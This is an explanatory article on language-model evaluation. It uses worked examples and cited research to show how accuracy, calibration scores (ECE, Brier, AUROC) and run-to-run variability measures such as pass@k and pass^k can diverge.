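# Why high accuracy can coexist with poor calibration and high variability in language model evaluations

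## What do accuracy, calibration and run-to-run variability each measure?

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Companies and researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an answer key or automatic check for marking each response right or wrong. They usually publish accuracy, the share of the questions or tasks that the model got right.

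Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, such as 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence in its answers matches the chance that they are right. Run-to-run variability is how much the results change when the model answers the same questions again. An accuracy of 80% doesn't determine either calibration or variability.

### Items, runs and the per-item success rate

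Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and one complete pass of a model through the benchmark is a run. A rerun repeats the pass with the same model, wording and settings. It generally doesn't reproduce every answer, because models ordinarily pick their tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. A single different token early in an answer can change everything after it.

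Each item has a success rate, p, which is the probability that the model gets it right on a fresh attempt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short programming problems for which the model Codex has success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On a single attempt, Codex is unlikely to fail the first problem and very unlikely to solve the third, but either can happen by chance.

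A single run shows none of these rates. It makes one attempt per item and records a 1 or a 0, and a 1 on the 0.17 problem looks exactly like a 1 on the 0.9 problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on an item into a fixed mean and a random part that averages out to zero:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

For an item marked right or wrong, the mean $x_i$ is p, the probability that the model answers correctly. The random part of the score has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. Averaging the scores from K attempts reduces the variance to p(1 − p)/K. When p is 0.5, a single score is always 0.5 away from the mean, while an average of 25 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.1. The benchmark's overall accuracy varies less from run to run than a single item's score because the random parts of different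 items partly cancel.

If a multiple-choice item makes the model answer immediately with a single letter, an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can get p without repeated runs, because p is the probability of the correct letter. This doesn't work if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the letter then depends on which reasoning it happened to produce.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 just to reduce the randomness in a model's answers. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the right answer to a true/false item with probability 0.6. At temperature 0 it should answer correctly every time, whereas if the probability were 0.4, it should fail every time. The change hides the model's uncertainty by rounding the success rate to 1 or 0, and strictly speaking it also means testing a different model. A per-item success rate therefore describes a model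 together with its settings.

### Where a confidence comes from

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that we treat as the model's probability of being right. Models don't come with a single standard score. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual methods of getting one into reading token probabilities, asking the model for a number, and checking whether repeated answers agree.

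Token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence score, since the model computes them anyway. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so a long correct answer would look more doubtful than a short one. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) corrects for length by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Some papers report perplexity, which is one divided by that mean, so low perplexity means high confidence.

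A token probability applies to a particular string of words. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that when a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even if the model has little doubt about the claim. The probability also depends on the preceding text, so the same answer gets a different score after a bare question than after a prompt that also asks for a confidence. The effect is extreme when the model writes out its reasoning first. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), which studies vision-language models, gives the example of a model that reasons its way to "3 inches" when the truth is 2. Once the reasoning has reached 3, the token "3" is very probable as the final answer, but that probability mostly reflects consistency with the reasoning.

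A stated confidence is simpler to get. The prompt asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, and the model writes, say, "0.9". For multiple-choice questions, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asks for a probability on every option and rescales the numbers when they don't add up to 1, so that 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. Asking for a probability works on any model that outputs text, including commercial ones whose token probabilities outsiders can't see. But the stated number is generated text, and *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) raises the possibility that a model writes "90%" because people who sound sure write that.

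*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, combines the two. It has the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that the answer is true, written P(True). In the version that Welch and colleagues use, the evaluator asks the model whether the answer is correct and reads the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The wording of the answer matters less here because the token probabilities are for a verdict on the answer.

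An evaluator can measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and taking the share of responses that give the most common answer. This requires neither access to the model's probabilities nor a self-assessment from the model. If the responses are free-form, the evaluator must first group those that give the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to reduce each response to a short canonical answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. If seven of ten responses mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin, the confidence in Paris is 0.7.

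One answer can get three different confidences this way. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Suppose the model answers "Paris" and, when asked how confident it is, says "95%". The probability of the whole string is 0.5. Agreement by meaning, with enough samples, is about 0.9, because the probabilities of the two Paris answers are added together. The stated confidence is 0.95.

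The three numbers differ because they measure different things. The 0.5 is the chance that the model produces those exact words, the 0.9 is the chance that it produces an answer with that meaning, and the 0.95 is a number it wrote as text. None of them is by definition the probability that the answer is correct. A model that had learned the wrong capital could produce the same three numbers for the wrong city.

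Agreement is easy to confuse with the per-item success rate, p, because both come from asking the same question repeatedly. The most common answer's share of the responses estimates p if that answer is right, but if it is wrong, p can't exceed the remaining share. Telling which case applies requires the answer key, which is why confidence has to be tested against outcomes.

### Calibration and how to score it

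Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence c:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. One wrong answer at confidence 0.8 doesn't show miscalibration, because one in five such answers should be wrong. The same model may be calibrated on one set of questions but not on another. When confidence is based on agreement among repeated answers, the most common answer is the one graded, because the confidence refers to that answer.

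In practice very few answers share exactly the same confidence, so evaluators group them into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. With n answers in M bins, where bin m holds $n_m$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

For example, ten answers might be split into two bins by confidence. Five have a confidence of 0.3, and two of them are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.9, and three of them are right.

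| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. Real evaluations more often use ten equal-width bins. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers with confidence of exactly 1.0, to separate out claims of complete certainty. The choice of bins affects the result, which is one of several known weaknesses of ECE.

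ECE measures the size of calibration errors but not their direction. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy when the difference is positive. In the example, average confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is 0.5, so overconfidence is 0.10, half the ECE. It is smaller because the model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, and the two errors partly cancel in the average.

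A reliability diagram shows both errors. It plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis, with a point or bar for each bin. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Our ten answers give one point at (0.3, 0.4), slightly above the diagonal, and another at (0.9, 0.6), well below it. ECE is the average vertical distance to the diagonal, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram doesn't show those shares. A large gap may come from only a few answers, so it's worth looking for a histogram of the confidences as well.

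The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example, a right answer at 0.3 confidence contributes 0.49 and a wrong one 0.09, while a right answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The ten contributions add up to 2.9, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.29. The two confident mistakes contribute the largest terms because squaring penalises large errors heavily.

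The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, a reported confidence of c has an expected penalty of 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c². This penalty is smallest at c = 0.7, where it equals 0.21, and rises to 0.30 at c = 1. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore have a Brier score well above zero.

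Calibration alone does not make a confidence useful. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that if a model with accuracy a attaches the same confidence q to every answer, its ECE is |a − q|. If five of its ten answers are right and q is 0.5, the ECE is zero and the Brier score is 0.25, both better than in our worked example. But those confidences would not help a user decide which five answers to double-check.

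The constant model lacks discrimination, which is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The five right and five wrong answers above make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4, and the other 12 are ties. If a tie counts as half, AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.6. The constant model's AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

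AUROC measures discrimination, which is whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, so it depends only on the order of the confidences. Dividing every confidence in the example by three would leave AUROC at 0.6. It would raise the ECE from 0.20 to 0.30, because ECE measures calibration, which is how closely the confidences match the share of answers that are correct.

### Measuring repetition

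Unlike the scores so far, run-to-run variability requires marking several attempts at the same item. The calculation starts with the model's estimated success rate on that item, which is c/n if it succeeds on c of n attempts.

Rabanser and colleagues turn this rate into an outcome consistency score, (2c/n − 1)², and average it over items. The score is 1 when every attempt at an item ends the same way and 0 when half succeed. Four successes in five attempts give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An item that the model fails on every attempt also scores 1, so high consistency does not imply high accuracy.

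Two other measures depend on whether repeated attempts succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. It suits programming problems, where automatic tests can identify a working program among the failures. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for a benchmark of customer-service agents, which are models that act in several steps through tools such as a booking system. It suits customer service because a customer whose refund goes wrong isn't helped by an agent that would have handled it correctly on another try.

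If we knew p, and the attempts were independent, both would be easy:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p = 0.8, then in k = 2 attempts it has a 0.96 chance of succeeding at least once and a 0.64 chance of succeeding both times. In practice, p is unknown and we have only a small number of attempts, n. The standard method estimates each chance by taking every possible set of k attempts from the n and calculating the fraction of sets in which at least one attempt succeeds, or in which all of them do.

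Say an item has five attempts, A to E, and only E fails. There are ten ways to choose two. Six of the pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD) consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 6/10 = 0.6. The other four pairs include E, but each also has a success in it. No pair fails entirely, so pass@2 is 1. In general, with the binomial coefficient counting the choices:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

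Plugging the observed 0.8 into the formulas for a known p gives biased estimates, as Chen and colleagues show for pass@k. With five attempts, squaring 0.8 gives 16/25, the share of successful pairs when an attempt may be paired with itself. Pairing a success with itself always gives two successes, which makes the estimate of pass^2 too high on average, and pairing a failure with itself always gives two failures, which makes the estimate of pass@2 too low. Choosing two different attempts removes both biases.

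An unbiased estimate for one item can still differ from the true value. If the model's true success rate on an item is 0.8, it will fail twice in a row 4% of the time, even if the estimated pass@2 is 1. The estimates become informative when averaged over many items. The order matters, so evaluators compute the estimates for each item first and then average them.

When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k are equal, and their average over items is ordinary accuracy. The gap between them widens as k grows. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses six attempts per item and sets k to 4. An item that the model solves in five of six attempts has a pass@4 of 1 and a pass^4 of one third. The paper treats pass@k as a model's ceiling and pass^k as its floor.

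Measures of run-to-run variability differ in what changes between attempts. In *τ-bench*, a second language model plays the customer, so the conversation varies between trials and some of the variability comes from the simulated customer. Kelly and colleagues also report a "family" version of pass^k, which requires the model to succeed on all k attempts at each of four closely related prompts. This measure combines strict reruns, in which the question stays the same, with changes to the question.

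## How can two models with the same accuracy differ in everything else?

Two models, A and B, can both have an accuracy of 90% on a benchmark of 100 items but reach it in different ways. Model A always solves the same 90 items and always fails the other ten. Model B solves every item with probability 0.9, and its attempts are independent. Real models fall somewhere between the two.

### Two ways to score 90

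Model A scores 90 on every run. Model B's score is the number of successes in 100 independent attempts, so its variance is 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 and its standard deviation is 3 points. About three in four of B's runs score between 87 and 93, and roughly one in eight scores exactly 90. Those runs look just like A's, with 90 ones and ten zeros.

Running the test a second time distinguishes the two models. A fails the same ten items again. B also fails about ten, but on average only one of them is an item it failed the first time, and about 18 of the 100 items change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. After five runs, A has answered 90 items correctly every time, but B has done so on only about 59, because its chance of getting any given item right five times in a row is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

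| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Standard deviation of the score | 0 points | 3 points |
| Items whose result changes between two runs | 0 | 18 on average |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| At least three of five attempts right | 90% | 99% |

Which model is better depends on how its answers are used. Rabanser and colleagues prefer models like A. They say an agent with 60% accuracy is far more manageable if it succeeds on a fixed subset of tasks than if it succeeds 60% of the time on every task. An engineer can find A's ten failures and send similar items to a person, but this doesn't work for B because its failures aren't confined to particular items.

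*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes cases where the less consistent model can do better. If a model has a better than even chance on every question, a majority vote over enough repeated answers brings its accuracy close to 100%. Five votes raise B's accuracy to 99%, but voting doesn't change A's. Wang also compares a model that has a 0.1 chance on every question with one that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. The second has five times the accuracy. But if a program can reliably check each answer, as it can for formal proofs, the first model eventually solves every question with repeated attempts, while the second stays at 50%.

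So repetition can cure B's weakness, though not for a customer who gets only one attempt at a refund.

### What accuracy fixes and what it leaves open

Averaged over items, the variance of a single attempt, p(1 − p), is the mean of p minus the mean of p². The mean of p is the accuracy, a. The variance of p across items is the mean of p² minus a². Adding the two cancels the p² terms and leaves a − a²:

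$$a(1-a) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p(1-p)}_{\text{rerun noise}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p \text{ across items}}_{\text{differences in difficulty}}$$

At 90% accuracy, the left side of the identity is 0.09. For model A, the rerun noise is zero because every p is 1 or 0. Its 90 solved items lie 0.1 above the mean and its ten failed items lie 0.9 below, so the second term is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. For model B, every p is 0.9, so the rerun noise is 0.09 and the second term is zero. Accuracy determines the sum but not how it divides between the two terms. Wang calls the rerun noise prediction variance and the second term data variance. The identity is an instance of the law of total variance.

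The variance of the benchmark score from run to run is the rerun noise divided by the number of items. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard deviation can therefore be anything from 0 to 3 points on 100 items, but at most 0.95 points on 1,000. Accuracy also limits pass^k, which must be between aᵏ and a. Model A is at the upper limit and model B is at the lower one.

The error bar that evaluators usually compute from a single run is the square root of a(1 − a)/N, where N is the number of items. It is 3 points for both A and B. It estimates how much the score would change on 100 new items from the same source, so it applies even to A, whose score never changes on the original items. A new set might contain seven items of the kind A can't solve, or 13. Wang gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true/false questions right. Even if both are fully deterministic, a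 gap of two questions is poor evidence that the second is better, because the choice of questions alone produces a standard deviation of five.

Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results, which reduces only the variation between reruns. With five attempts per question, the standard deviation of B's score falls from 3 points to 1.3. Repeating the same questions doesn't reduce the 3-point uncertainty in how A would score on new ones.

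Real models seem to fall between A and B, judging by Wang's data. Their success rates across items fit a beta distribution with parameters a and 1 − a, which is concentrated near 0 and 1. Under that distribution, the two parts of the identity are exactly equal. A model with 90% accuracy would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points on 100 items, a pass^5 of 79% and a pass@5 of 98%, about midway between A and B. Wang also found that success rates are more concentrated near 0 and 1 for more accurate models, which puts those models closer to A. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions follows B's pattern exactly, with a success rate of 0.25 on every item.

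Wang's fit pools the answers of models with similar accuracy, so it can't distinguish an item that one model always solves and another never solves from an item that both solve half the time. Individual models may therefore be closer to A than the pooled curves suggest.

A model's position can also change with temperature. Wang compared models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about short programs, at two temperatures. Rerun noise was the larger part of the total at 0.8, and differences between items were the larger part at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. (Wang measured this on differences between pairs of models, and the same law applies to them.) A company can thus make a model more like A or more like B by changing the temperature, with little visible effect on its accuracy.

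### Adding confidence

Neither model has a confidence yet, and an accuracy of 90% leaves almost any set of numbers open. Here are three possibilities for A:

| A's confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.0981 |
| Always 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.98 when right, 0.2 when wrong | 0.038 | 1 | 0.0044 |

With a constant confidence q, as in the first two rows, the ECE is |a − q|. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the Brier score, which rearranges to:

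$$\mathrm{Brier} = (a-q)^2 + a(1-a)$$

Both scores depend on accuracy as well as confidence. If a model always gives a confidence of 0.99, raising its accuracy from 90% to 95% lowers its ECE from 0.09 to 0.04, even though its confidence has not changed.

In the third row, the ECE is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038, which is worse than the ECE of a constant confidence of 0.9. But a user who rechecks every answer with a confidence below 0.5 will catch all ten errors by checking ten answers. The third row's Brier score is about one-twentieth of the constant's, and lower is better.

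The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 why the two scores disagree. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out his result, which splits the Brier score into three terms. Group the answers by confidence, and let group k contain $n_k$ of the n answers, with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

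Murphy called the first term "reliability", which is confusing because a larger value is worse. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the confidence groups. The uncertainty term is the Brier score of a forecaster who always gives the overall accuracy as the confidence, and it doesn't depend on the confidences a model reports.

A constant confidence puts every answer in one group, so its resolution is zero. A constant 0.9 also has no miscalibration, so its score is just the uncertainty term, 0.09. A constant 0.99 adds 0.0081 of miscalibration and scores worse than a forecaster who knows only the average accuracy. The third confidence has a small miscalibration of 0.0044, but its two groups have accuracies of 1 and 0. Its resolution is therefore 0.09, the largest possible value, which cancels the uncertainty term.

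The uncertainty term is a(1 − a), as in the variance identity. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives Murphy's split from the law of total variance too, using confidence levels instead of items.

A model can have high resolution even if it is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that an exactly inverted forecast also has maximal resolution. If A gave confidence 0 to its right answers and 1 to its wrong ones, its resolution would still be 0.09, but its miscalibration would be 1 and its Brier score would be 1, the worst possible. Its AUROC would be 0, because AUROC depends on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

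### Why variability is not miscalibration

B can be perfectly calibrated even though its results are highly variable and it can't be counted on for any item. Suppose B gives a confidence of 0.9 for every item before answering. Its chance of being right is 0.9 each time, so 0.9 is the confidence with the best expected Brier score. Nobody could do better before seeing the answer, even with complete knowledge of B and the benchmark. B's AUROC is 0.5 because no item is riskier than any other, so that score isn't a fault.

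If A gives a confidence of 0.9 for every item, it gets an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.09, the same as B apart from chance fluctuations in B's scores. This is a poor forecast for A, because the outcome of each item is certain in advance and the confidence doesn't reflect it.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) distinguishes A from B by dividing the expected score into calibration error, the information lost in reducing everything known about a case to one number, and unavoidable loss. In the paper's example, the true probability is 0.9 for some cases and 0.1 for others, but the forecast is 0.5 for all of them. The forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. A's 0.09 is likewise all lost information, while B's 0.09 is all unavoidable loss, matching the two parts of the variance identity. Telling these losses apart requires reruns, because ECE,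 AUROC and the Brier score from a single run can't distinguish them.

### Confidence in one response and in the success rate

B's 0.9 is the best forecast before B answers. After B answers, a reader can notice an arithmetic slip and lower the confidence for that answer alone. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two uses of confidence. Response calibration compares a confidence with whether one particular response is right, while capability calibration compares it with the item's success rate, p.

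The ideal confidence in a single response is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, while the ideal confidence in capability is p. These are equal for A, so A could assign 0.98 to the items it solves and 0.2 to the others without reference to its answers. For B, an ideal judge of responses would give 0 to about ten answers on each run, on different items each time, while the ideal confidence in B's capability would stay at 0.9 throughout.

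Yang, Wu and colleagues prove that the corresponding Brier scores differ by the rerun noise:

$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{capability}} = \mathrm{Brier}_{\text{response}} - \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

The response score here is the expected value over repeated sampling. With a constant confidence of 0.9, both models have a response score of 0.09. Subtracting the rerun noise leaves 0.09 for A and 0 for B, so by capability calibration, B's forecast is perfect and A's is poor.

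To estimate p, they sampled 100 responses per question from three open-weight models: Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They then split questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA by whether Olmo got them right or wrong on one sampled response. In both groups, Olmo's success rates covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Many success rates in their data are near 0 or 1, though, so these models behave much like A on many questions.

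The distinction matters when predicting what more attempts will achieve. If B fails an item once, a forecaster who relies on that result will expect B to fail every time, but B's pass@5 on the item is 99.999%. Yang, Wu and colleagues measured this error on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, by predicting each problem's pass@k from whether one response was correct. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error rose from 0.054 at k = 1 to 0.154 at k = 64.

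They also trained a linear probe, a simple predictor that uses the model's internal activations at the end of the question. The probe's error was 0.047 at k = 1 and 0.013 at k = 64. A rough estimate of the success rate was more useful than perfect knowledge of one outcome. The estimate is also available before the model responds, which matters to a company deciding how many attempts to make at each question, because it can't check a response without first paying to generate it.

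The researchers asked each model how likely it was to answer a question correctly, with mixed results. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b had a capability Brier score of 0.019, which is very good. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.467, worse than the 0.311 that random numbers between 0 and 1 would have scored. A correction fitted to questions with known results brought Qwen3-8B's score down to 0.027. Some of that gain may come simply from lowering all the model's estimates, since it rarely answers such questions correctly.

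### When calibration requires disagreement

An older result about image classifiers seems to contradict the claim that calibration and variability are separate. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network repeatedly with different random seeds. Two such networks disagreed about as often as each was wrong. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks that differed only in random starting values had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images. When they differed in training data instead, the figures were 34.1% and 35.4%.

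The explanation defines confidence as the share of training runs that choose a given class. In a task with two classes, yes and no, consider the images for which a share q of the runs predict yes. Two runs disagree on such an image with probability 2q(1 − q). If the shares are calibrated, the true answer is yes for a fraction q of these images, and a run gets those wrong with probability 1 − q. The true answer is no for the remaining 1 − q, and a run gets those wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which also equals 2q(1 − q). Because this holds for every q, two runs from a calibrated set disagree as often, on average across all images, as a single run errs.

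Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, turned this into a prediction about scores. On each of these images p is either q or 1 − q, so p(1 − p) is half the error rate. If the runs are about equally good overall, the variance of the score on n two-class items is therefore

$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6% of the differences in standard deviation between tasks. With more than two classes there is only a lower bound, the error rate divided by n times the number of classes. Jordan also found that fully trained networks missed different test images but were almost equally accurate overall. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.15 percentage points on the fixed test set but an estimated 0.03 points on the whole population of such images.

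For 100 yes/no items and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Neither A nor B fits the formula, because two runs of A never disagree and two runs of B disagree on 18% of items on average. A model that fits would always solve 80 items and guess at random on the other 20. Its accuracy would also be 90%, but two of its runs would disagree on 10% of items on average, and its answers over many runs would split evenly between yes and no on the items it guesses.

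Agreement among repeated answers is therefore a poor measure of confidence for both A and B on yes/no items. A gives the same answer every time, so its confidence is 100% on every item and it is overconfident by 10 points. About 90% of B's answers to an item match its most common answer, but with enough samples that answer is nearly always right, so B is underconfident by about 10 points.

The apparent contradiction comes from how confidence is measured. Calibration forces runs to disagree only when confidence is the spread of answers across runs. Jiang and colleagues point out that the result also covers a single calibrated network whose answers are sampled from its own probabilities. For example, a language model that picks a letter at random according to calibrated token probabilities must disagree with itself as often as it is wrong. This requirement doesn't apply to a confidence that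 the model states separately, so A can give 0.98 and 0.2 where they match its accuracy and never change an answer.

Reversing the argument to estimate a model's error rate from its disagreement, without an answer key, is risky. Kirsch and Gal (2022) showed in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the calibration of a set of networks can get worse as their disagreement rises, which is when an error estimate would be most useful, and that checking calibration on new data requires the labels the method was meant to avoid.

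### What high accuracy does guarantee

At 100% accuracy, a(1 − a) is zero and so are both of its parts. Every item's success rate is 1, so every rerun gets the same score. Near 100%, variability and overconfidence are still limited. With 98% accuracy on 100 items, the standard deviation between runs is at most 1.4 points. Average confidence can't exceed 1, so the model can be overconfident by at most 2 points on average.

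These limits barely constrain a model's confidence in its individual errors. A model with 98% accuracy that gives every answer a confidence of 1, including its mistakes, has an ECE of only 0.02. High accuracy also doesn't prevent underconfidence. A model that is always right but always gives a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of 0.5.

One objection to measuring consistency and calibration separately is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, so researchers could just work on capability. Rabanser and colleagues, who count both properties as parts of reliability, discuss this objection. A model that never fails is trivially consistent, and it is calibrated if it expresses full certainty in every answer. They compare this to fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors can't make more of them for one group than for another.

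They reply that the argument holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy. They say current models are far from this on realistic agent tasks, and they expect that to last because researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its developers can find and guard against, while the other fails on a different set each time.

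The reply is right, but the room for divergence shrinks steadily as accuracy rises, not only at 100%. Even Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency score, which equals 1 minus four times the rerun noise, can be as low as 0 for a model with 50% accuracy but can't fall below 0.64 at 90% or 0.92 at 98%. For someone who asks a single question and reads the answer, the other measures add little once a model has 98% accuracy, except a warning about which answers are wrong.

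The objection is much weaker for work that has to succeed many times. A model with 98% accuracy will succeed 50 times in a row on 98% of tasks if it is like A, but on only 36% if it is like B. Whether models become more like A as they improve has to be measured, and in tests of 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

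## Why does training that raises accuracy leave confidence miscalibrated?

A language model goes through several stages of training, which score its output differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it scores best when its probabilities match how often each token actually comes next. Developers then teach it to follow instructions, using example answers and people's choices between pairs of answers. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts maths or programming problems and gets a reward when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. In RLVR, a model can score higher by putting nearly all its probability on the answer most likely to be correct.

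### What next-token training rewards

Pretraining uses log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule. Suppose 100 passages look alike to the model, and the next word is "yes" in 80 of them and "no" in the other 20. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

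$$-0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is smallest at q = 0.8, where it equals 0.50. It rises to 0.54 at q = 0.9 and 0.93 at q = 0.99, and it is infinite at q = 1.

This explains why the probabilities of single tokens should be calibrated, but an answer can run to many tokens and have many phrasings. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for whole answers. If a model often puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting all phrasings, but such answers are right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by moving some probability away from that answer whenever it is at 70%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn. For that, the model must in effect represent how likely it is to arrive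 at each answer before it writes the first word.

They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring confidence by the agreement among 50 sampled answers. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The same models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through maths problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the samples gave it. This fits the explanation, since a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it beforehand. Reasoning can therefore worsen calibration without any change in training.

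A proper scoring rule guarantees much less on examples that a model has already memorized. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. Guo and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a 110-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Log loss on the test images fell sharply after 250 passes through the data, then rose. While it rose, test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

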